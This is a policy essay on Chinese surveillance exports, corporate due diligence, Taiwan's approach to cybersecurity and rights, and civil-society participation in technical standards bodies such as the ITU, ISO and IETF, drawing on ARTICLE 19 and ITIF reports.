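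Build Technology Converge, the business partner, should have asked Yitu about its other police customers and Auxiliary Force how it would handle mistakes. It could have insisted on a right to suspend work, disclosed its own role, and refused to connect the cameras to a live watch list without safeguards. But a small installer has little influence over Yitu or the national police. ARTICLE 19 sees a better opportunity in Telenor, the Norwegian telecoms company that co-owns CelcomDigi, a Malaysian operator that works with Huawei and ZTE.

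Finally, someone whom the cameras wrongly identified would need a way to complain, correct the record and obtain compensation.

Yitu's record in China was also a concern. The United States blacklisted the company in October 2019 for its role in the repression in Xinjiang. A buyer in early 2018 could not have known about the listing, but it could have asked whether Yitu worked for the police there. After the listing, ongoing due diligence would have required Auxiliary Force to reconsider. ARTICLE 19 wants Malaysia to end all partnerships with Yitu, so in its view even a perfect impact assessment could not have justified the purchase.

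Buying the cameras from a company with a clean record would remove that objection, but not the ones about mosques and watch lists. Those objections are becoming more pressing. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* reports that Malaysia's police chief named AI as a priority in June 2025.

### Voluntary principles and binding rules

None of these companies had to follow the Guiding Principles, which are voluntary. ARTICLE 19 replies that the principles have become normal in the technology industry, where companies such as Meta have adopted human-rights policies based on them. But its own September 2024 report found that rigorous due diligence did not appear to be common and that companies too often cited local law to justify taking part in abuses.

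Binding law would be a better answer, but the European Union has partly retreated from it. A 2024 directive required large companies to carry out human-rights and environmental due diligence. In December 2025, before it had begun to apply, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to delay compliance until July 2029. They also dropped a common EU rule on civil liability, which would have helped victims seek compensation. Even the original directive mostly concerned a company's suppliers and distribution, and did not cover what a police force does with a camera after buying it.

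The EU's export rules address that use more directly. Since 2021, exporters have needed a licence for unlisted surveillance technology if the authorities warn them that a buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human-rights violations. Exporters who discover such a plan through their own checks must report it. In October 2024 the European Commission issued guidelines for those checks. But the rules define the technology as equipment specially designed for covert surveillance, so they may not cover a camera that an officer wears openly.

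In the United States, due diligence on how customers use surveillance technology is still voluntary. In June 2026, *Democracy by Design*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, called on the government to require this due diligence by law and expand export controls.

### Paying for an alternative

Restraint leaves poorer countries without a network, and Chinese equipment is often the cheapest available. Tai told Hendrix that when she asks people in developing countries whether they worry about China collecting their data, they say they are worried about their next meal. She thinks it is acceptable for a country to choose a Chinese supplier on price after a genuine public debate.

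Caster agreed that people need connectivity and informed decisions. He wants democracies to invest more in networks on terms that respect rights, because otherwise China fills the gap. His position has to be stricter than Tai's in one respect, because a public debate cannot authorise a majority to put a minority under unlawful surveillance. The Yitu sale also shows that it is hard to compete on price when the dealer or vendor is prepared to bear most of the cost.

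Cheaper loans will not persuade every buyer to choose an open network. Caster told Noubel, in *How China's model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia*, that some elites want digital development and some also want to copy China's methods of controlling people. Cheaper loans may win over the first group, but an open network would not give the second group the control it wants.

The 2024 report asked Washington to expand programmes such as the Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership under the US Agency for International Development (USAID). It called for more money for local civil-society groups to monitor their governments and argue against Chinese-style rules. Instead, the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025 and cancelled most of USAID's programmes. The agency stopped running aid projects that July, when the State Department took over what was left.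 Other departments were also involved in the partnership, so some of its work may have continued. In January 2026 the administration also announced that it would leave the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that the report had asked to support alternative infrastructure.

Europe still has Global Gateway, an investment programme launched in 2021 with a target of €300 billion by 2027. The programme covers energy, transport and health as well as digital networks, and it doesn't replace American support for local campaigners.

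### Double standards

The United States is awkwardly placed to champion this cause. *China's Techno-Authoritarianism Has Gone Global* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) described the "checkered history" of the country and its technology companies, and urged Washington to set an example by reforming its own surveillance. Human Rights Watch (2023) also pointed out that accounts of surveillance in China often leave out the role of Western policing doctrines and technology.

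When Hendrix raised the charge of double standards, Caster called it the argument of repressive states. He said that people everywhere want to speak freely online and that a Chinese diplomat, P. C. Chang, helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This is a good answer to the claim that rights are a Western idea, but it doesn't address the complaint that Western governments apply rights selectively. A Thai activist who accepts the whole Declaration could still make that complaint.

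The 2024 report recommends that Thailand end its partnerships with the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii, Russia's NtechLab and Israel's NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus. It urges the United States to hold allies such as Thailand to account and warns against embracing Vietnam, another repressive state, merely because it is wary of China.

Governments might also use the language of rights to pursue a trade war. Human Rights Watch (2022) cites the first Trump administration's Clean Network programme, which encouraged other countries to choose companies that met certain standards, mainly being from a democracy with the rule of law. A test like that would exclude Yitu but admit an American company selling the same cameras for the same mosques. ARTICLE 19 asks the US government to give human rights the same emphasis as national security and trade promotion, but does not explain what should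 happen when they conflict. None of its six recommendations to the United States concerns American surveillance, although its general advice to democracies covers their laws and exports.

The US State Department's human-rights bureau funded the project behind ARTICLE 19's September 2024 report on companies. ARTICLE 19 disclosed the funding and took sole responsibility for the text, and its opposition to the TikTok law is evidence of independence. Still, the funding will help Beijing dismiss such criticism as American policy.

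### Taiwan as the positive model

Caster's preferred alternative is Taiwan, which has more reason than most democracies to put security first. Its government faced about 2.4 million cyberattacks a day in 2024, twice as many as the year before. Caster and his colleague Liu I-Chen argue in The Diplomat's *How Taiwan Balances Cybersecurity With Human Rights in Resisting China* that Taiwan has nonetheless kept protecting networks separate from controlling speech. When a bill to regulate online platforms caused controversy in 2022, the digital minister, Audrey Tang, said regulating content was outside her ministry's role.

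Taiwan also publishes draft laws on an online platform where citizens can comment. According to ARTICLE 19, commenters on the cybersecurity bill asked when officials should be able to inspect private companies and what would prevent abuse. Officials narrowed the range of companies the bill covered, but left the frequency and methods of inspections to later regulations.

The stronger evidence is Taiwan's plan for an electronic identity card with an embedded chip, which the government announced in 2018 and suspended in 2021. Human-rights groups objected to the privacy risks, and more than 200 experts supported a petition against making the card compulsory. They wanted a privacy law and an independent data-protection agency first. The suspension suggests that public participation in Taiwan can change a decision as well as record complaints about it.

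ARTICLE 19 admits several weaknesses. The digital ministry would not publish its list of products banned as security risks, arguing that disclosure would help hostile actors. Agencies' responsibilities overlap, and an anonymous expert told ARTICLE 19 that the ministry had very little power to set cybersecurity norms. Some legislators have proposed writing cyber sovereignty into law. ARTICLE 19 says these attempts have failed, but it traces one provision of the National Security Act to such a proposal. The provision, which it quotes, extends national security to cyberspace within Taiwan's territory. This wording is much milder than China's doctrine because it only asserts jurisdiction.

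A more serious test came in December 2025, after the 2025 report, when Taiwan's interior ministry ordered a one-year block on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social-media app with millions of Taiwanese users. The ministry cited online fraud. ARTICLE 19 had said in a September 2024 report that blocking a widely used social-media site is disproportionate and cannot be justified under the three-part test. By that standard, Taiwan should have pursued the fraudsters and left the app online.

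## Civil society in technical standards and international bodies

Taiwan has little formal say in the international bodies that write technical standards, the agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together. Because it is not a UN member, it has no seat at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. It also doesn't belong to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ARTICLE 19 still wants Taiwanese civil-society groups to take part in standards work, along with groups from the rest of the Indo-Pacific. If they can object while engineers are drafting a standard, they may keep a harmful feature out of the cameras and networks that governments buy.

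### How a standard is made

A company or government usually starts the process by proposing a new standard to a committee of specialists. If the committee accepts the proposal, an editor prepares a draft and the members argue over changes, often for a couple of years.

Standards bodies have different rules for approving texts. The ITU sends most technical texts to its members for a final four-week comment period and approves them if nobody raises a substantive objection. It consults governments at greater length on texts with policy or regulatory consequences. ISO ballots its national members, and a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, look for "rough consensus" instead of holding formal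 votes, and a steering group then reviews the text.

An approved standard has no effect until somebody adopts it. Manufacturers can build it into their products, buyers can ask for it in tenders, or governments can write it into law.

Small design choices can determine what censors and police can see. Browsers have traditionally revealed a website's name to anyone watching the network when they open an encrypted connection, so a censor can block the site without reading its pages. A newer IETF extension encrypts the name. In 2012, by contrast, the ITU approved a standard for deep packet inspection, the technique in the monitoring system that ZTE agreed to supply to Iran. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* that the standard includes an option to inspect encrypted traffic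 and barely acknowledges the risk to privacy. ITIF adds that it is unclear who uses the standard.

### Who may take part

| | ITU standardization sector | ISO | IETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governments | National standards bodies, one per country | Individual participants, by rough consensus |
| Cost | Long-standing annual rates of 31,800 Swiss francs (roughly $40,000) for a full company member, 10,600 for an associate and 3,975 for a university | Varies, because each national body sets its own charges | No membership fee; around $1,000 to attend a meeting in person, with fee waivers for remote participants |
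| Who can read drafts | Members | Committee members, with wider consultation at a late stage in many countries | Anyone |

The ITU is the hardest of the three for a small organisation to enter. Full membership costs about as much as a researcher's salary in much of the Indo-Pacific, and ITIF notes that even paying companies cannot formally vote on which standards the ITU adopts. The ITU can waive its fees for some international non-profits, but this is more likely to help a global organisation than a local group in Nepal.

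People normally take part in ISO through their country's standards body, so a Vietnamese activist would need a place on a committee that her government controls. International organisations can sometimes join as liaisons, which lets them comment but not vote.

Governments could include civil society groups in their ITU delegations, but those most in need of outside criticism are the least likely to do so. ARTICLE 19 wrote in 2024 that Thailand's digital ministry, which it considers closely aligned with Chinese technology companies, had been the only Thai ministry attending ITU meetings.

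### Facial recognition at the ITU in 2019

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies including ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other kinds of surveillance. ITIF describes a facial-recognition draft that would have required systems to keep a database of people's features, including race, skin colour, face style, birthmarks and scars. The draft suggested that police could use the systems to examine people in public places, employers could use them to check attendance, and the authorities could find criminals in hiding by comparing a "fugitive library" with a "local population library".

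A common format for describing faces has the innocent purpose of letting one company's camera work with another's database. But software can match two photographs without a field for race, and adding one lets the police search for every member of an ethnic group as well as for a particular suspect. The population library has the same defect as China's real-name rule, because it subjects everyone to a search to find a few people. Human-rights lawyers objected that the draft went beyond technical specification and gave policy advice.

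The department responsible for the ITU's study groups acknowledged that civil-society and consumer-protection organisations rarely attended standards meetings. Mehwish Ansari of ARTICLE 19 told the Financial Times that virtually no experts on human rights or data protection were present at these meetings.

The public record of what happened next is poor. In its submission to a UN inquiry that reported in 2023, ITIF still treated the adoption of such a standard as hypothetical. This suggests the ITU had not approved the draft in its original form, though a committee could have deleted the offensive field and approved the rest. Only members can read the drafts, so the public could not follow the changes as the committee made them.

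Also in 2019, Huawei officials proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic architecture that would have made equipment vendors and state bodies gatekeepers. According to ITIF, China failed to win the backing of the ITU's Asian members as a group but persuaded Malaysia to lead the effort. Industry representatives eventually warned the US government, which worked with the EU and other countries to defeat the proposal. Outsiders who understood the technology gave the warning, as ARTICLE 19 hopes civil society will, but they needed governments to act on it.

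### Standards by bilateral agreement

China also promotes its standards outside these bodies. According to ARTICLE 19's 2025 report, China had signed 85 agreements on technical standards with 49 countries, including Indonesia and Pakistan, by 2019. The 2024 report says that China's second Belt and Road Forum, held in 2019, "concluded with" these agreements, so it is unclear whether China signed them all at the forum or over several years.

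The number of agreements shows how widely China has pursued them, but it is weak evidence of what they do. One might only have two countries recognise each other's safety tests, while another might commit a government to Chinese specifications for surveillance cameras. ARTICLE 19 says the agreements lack transparency, so outsiders can't tell how many are of each kind. ARTICLE 19's remedy also has a gap here, because a seat at the ITU gives civil society no access to a deal between two governments. Its separate demand that governments publish their digital agreements with China would help more with such deals.

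### Money, training and time

In its 2024 report, ARTICLE 19 asks the "internet freedom community", meaning sympathetic governments and organisations, to put more money, training and time into helping civil society join standards bodies, with priority for people from the Indo-Pacific. It also asks technology companies to make standards work transparent and accessible to civil society wherever China is promoting its own specifications. It recommends funding, partnerships and openings at international forums for Taiwanese groups.

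In its 2025 report, ARTICLE 19 urges other countries to press for Taiwan's inclusion. It also urges Taiwanese companies and civic-technology groups to take part at every opportunity. The IETF is the obvious place to start, because it admits individuals whether or not the UN recognises their government.

These recommendations are sensible but vague, with no budget and nothing to specify which committees matter most. "Accessible" presumably includes access to drafts, yet neither report recommends that the ITU publish its drafts. The mandatory public consultation in the 2025 report concerns legislation. Publishing the drafts would cost less than any other available reform, and the IETF already publishes its own.

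The 2024 report also says that civil society should take part "in ways that push back on China's efforts". This is too narrow, because a rights expert should object to a data field for race in a technical standard no matter which country's company proposes it.

The UN human rights office avoided that problem in its 2023 report on standard-setting. ARTICLE 19 quotes three of its recommendations:

- States should neither develop nor allow standards that "could foreseeably facilitate human rights violations and abuses".
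- Standards bodies should review how their operations affect human rights.
- Technology companies should respect human rights in standards work and make their conduct there consistent with their public commitments.

If these recommendations had applied in 2019, China would have had to withhold support for the facial-recognition draft, and other governments would have had to oppose it. The ITU would have had to ask why its procedures allowed a database field for race, and ZTE and Dahua would have had to assess the risks before proposing anything. The UN office cannot enforce the recommendations, but ARTICLE 19's remedy would help by paying for people who can notice when a government or company ignores them.

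### Multistakeholder and multilateral governance

Only governments make the rules in multilateral governance, while multistakeholder governance also includes companies, engineers, academics and civil society. In his 2026 article *Autocrats Are Collaborating on Next-Generation Internet Controls. Michael Caster Unpacks the Implications*, Caster prefers the multistakeholder approach. He says it promises to be more transparent and inclusive, especially for people from the Global South, and cites the São Paulo Guidelines, a 2024 set of principles for running such processes.

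Caster warns against what China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, calls "true-multilateralism". In his view, China uses the phrase to promote an "exclusionary vision" in which international cooperation is reserved for governments. He thinks China also wants to move decisions towards institutions where it has more influence, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security bloc, and the World Internet Conference, which China has hosted since 2014. The doctrine of cyber sovereignty suits a government-only forum because every member has an interest in avoiding outside interference.

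China's own institutions give Caster reason to worry. ARTICLE 19 points out that the Cyberspace Administration of China oversees censorship and also leads policy on artificial intelligence. As of December 2024, its director was also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. In a forum limited to governments, such officials can speak for Chinese internet users with no independent Chinese group present to contradict them.

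Multilateral rule-making cannot be the whole problem, because governments negotiated and adopted both the ICCPR and the Universal Declaration. A small country also has an equal vote in a multilateral body, but it may have no large company or well-funded campaign group to send to a multistakeholder one. Caster's objection is persuasive when a government-only process decides how people may speak or who may watch them, but it would be odd to apply it to every intergovernmental agreement on radio frequencies.

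### The ITU, the UN and a new AI organisation in 2026

The multistakeholder approach has survived recent UN negotiations. In December 2025, twenty years after the World Summit on the Information Society, the General Assembly completed a review of internet governance and made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent part of the UN. The forum is an annual meeting open to governments, companies and civil society. It cannot make binding rules, so its permanence guarantees people a place to speak without giving them control over standards.

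Democracies also did well in the ITU elections in Doha in November 2026. Members re-elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as secretary-general, and Japan's Seizo Onoe will lead the standardization sector. Russia won no leadership post, though China won seats on the ITU's council and its radio board. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, concluded that overt battles over internet governance appeared to be fading. She had managed the US government's withdrawal from oversight of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses.

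Her article appeared a week before the conference ended, and the outcome is less clear than she suggests. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that governments arrived with competing proposals on the ITU's role in internet governance. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the open internet, opposed the proposals to extend the ITU's work into internet architecture and identifiers. The closing announcement did not explain how delegates had resolved the dispute. Only authorised ITU users could read the provisional final text, so a local rights group would have had to wait to learn what its government had signed.

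Caster's article warned about China's "recently proposed" World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish it, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). The founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan and Laos, as well as Indonesia and Pakistan, two of the three countries that ARTICLE 19 studied in 2025.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai and committed to "extensive consultation" and a people-centred approach. The Chinese state news agency's article mentions no role for companies, academics or civil society, which supports Caster's prediction about the form the organisation would take. It is too early to tell whether the organisation will write standards or weaken protections for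 speech and privacy.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. The next day he said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Many governments that are not close to China would agree. Caster would presumably answer that each nation's seat goes to its government, and that some governments exclude their critics.

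### Whether standards are the right target

ITIF argues that human-rights advocates should lobby legislators instead of focusing on technical standards. Standards are voluntary technical tools, it says, while governments impose their values through laws and regulations. If the ITU approved an abusive facial-recognition standard, the United States or Britain could ignore it, and companies would have little reason to use a specification that major markets rejected.

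This is a good argument for a country with a large market and many specialists, but a weaker one for a poorer country that relies on the ITU for expertise. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that developing countries commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Voluntary standards can also become part of binding rules through trade law. Under the World Trade Organization agreement whose openness rules ITIF praises, members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

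ITIF also argues that the problem is largely confined to the ITU, because governments control it. It says that one does not hear of human-rights concerns at more open bodies, such as ISO and 3GPP, the industry partnership that writes mobile-phone standards. But concerns may go unreported there only because nobody is looking for them. One 3GPP group specifies how mobile networks deliver intercepted communications to the authorities. Court-ordered interception can be lawful, but the design of the system still affects privacy.

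ITIF and ARTICLE 19 agree on more than this dispute suggests. ITIF opposes a government takeover of standards and wants meetings to be open. It also says that rights advocates will achieve nothing without technical knowledge, because committees decide on "technical merit, not normative arguments about values". By asking for training, ARTICLE 19 accepts the need for expertise. ITIF's own examples show that technical decisions can also reflect values, in this case a view about privacy. The IETF has long refused to consider wiretapping requirements in its work, and in 2014 it declared pervasive monitoring an attack that protocol designers should resist.

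### What a seat is worth

ARTICLE 19 has some experience bringing human rights into technical standards work. In 2017 Niels ten Oever, then on its staff, and the researcher Corinne Cath published a document through the IETF's research arm on how to examine a protocol's effects on human rights. It lists questions for engineers, such as whether a design exposes users' identities or makes censorship easier. Its use is voluntary, so its influence depends on persuading the people who write the protocols.

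Advocates can fail to persuade a standards body even when they have a vote and know the technology. In 2017 the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages, considered a standard for playing copy-protected video in browsers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group and a member of the consortium, feared that companies would use copyright law against researchers who exposed security flaws. It proposed that members promise not to sue these researchers. The consortium approved the standard without that promise, with about 58 per cent of the votes, and the foundation resigned.

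Companies have a large advantage in open forums because they can pay engineers to attend meetings for years, draft the text and test it in products. A campaign group may send one person who also has other work. Huawei is among the most active companies at the IETF, so openness does not keep Chinese companies out, nor should it, but it does let anyone see and criticise their proposals. A grant for one trip to Geneva would do little to offset the companies' advantage, but a salary for someone to follow the same committee for five years might do a good deal.

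Even a well-staffed group could not prevent every abuse, because many of the standards that surveillance depends on are harmless. The ITU and ISO developed the video-compression standard H.264, which makes video calls and films practical on ordinary connections. Security cameras use it too, including those that police point at mosques. No rights expert would have had a good reason to block the standard. Preventing that use requires privacy law, procurement rules and export controls.
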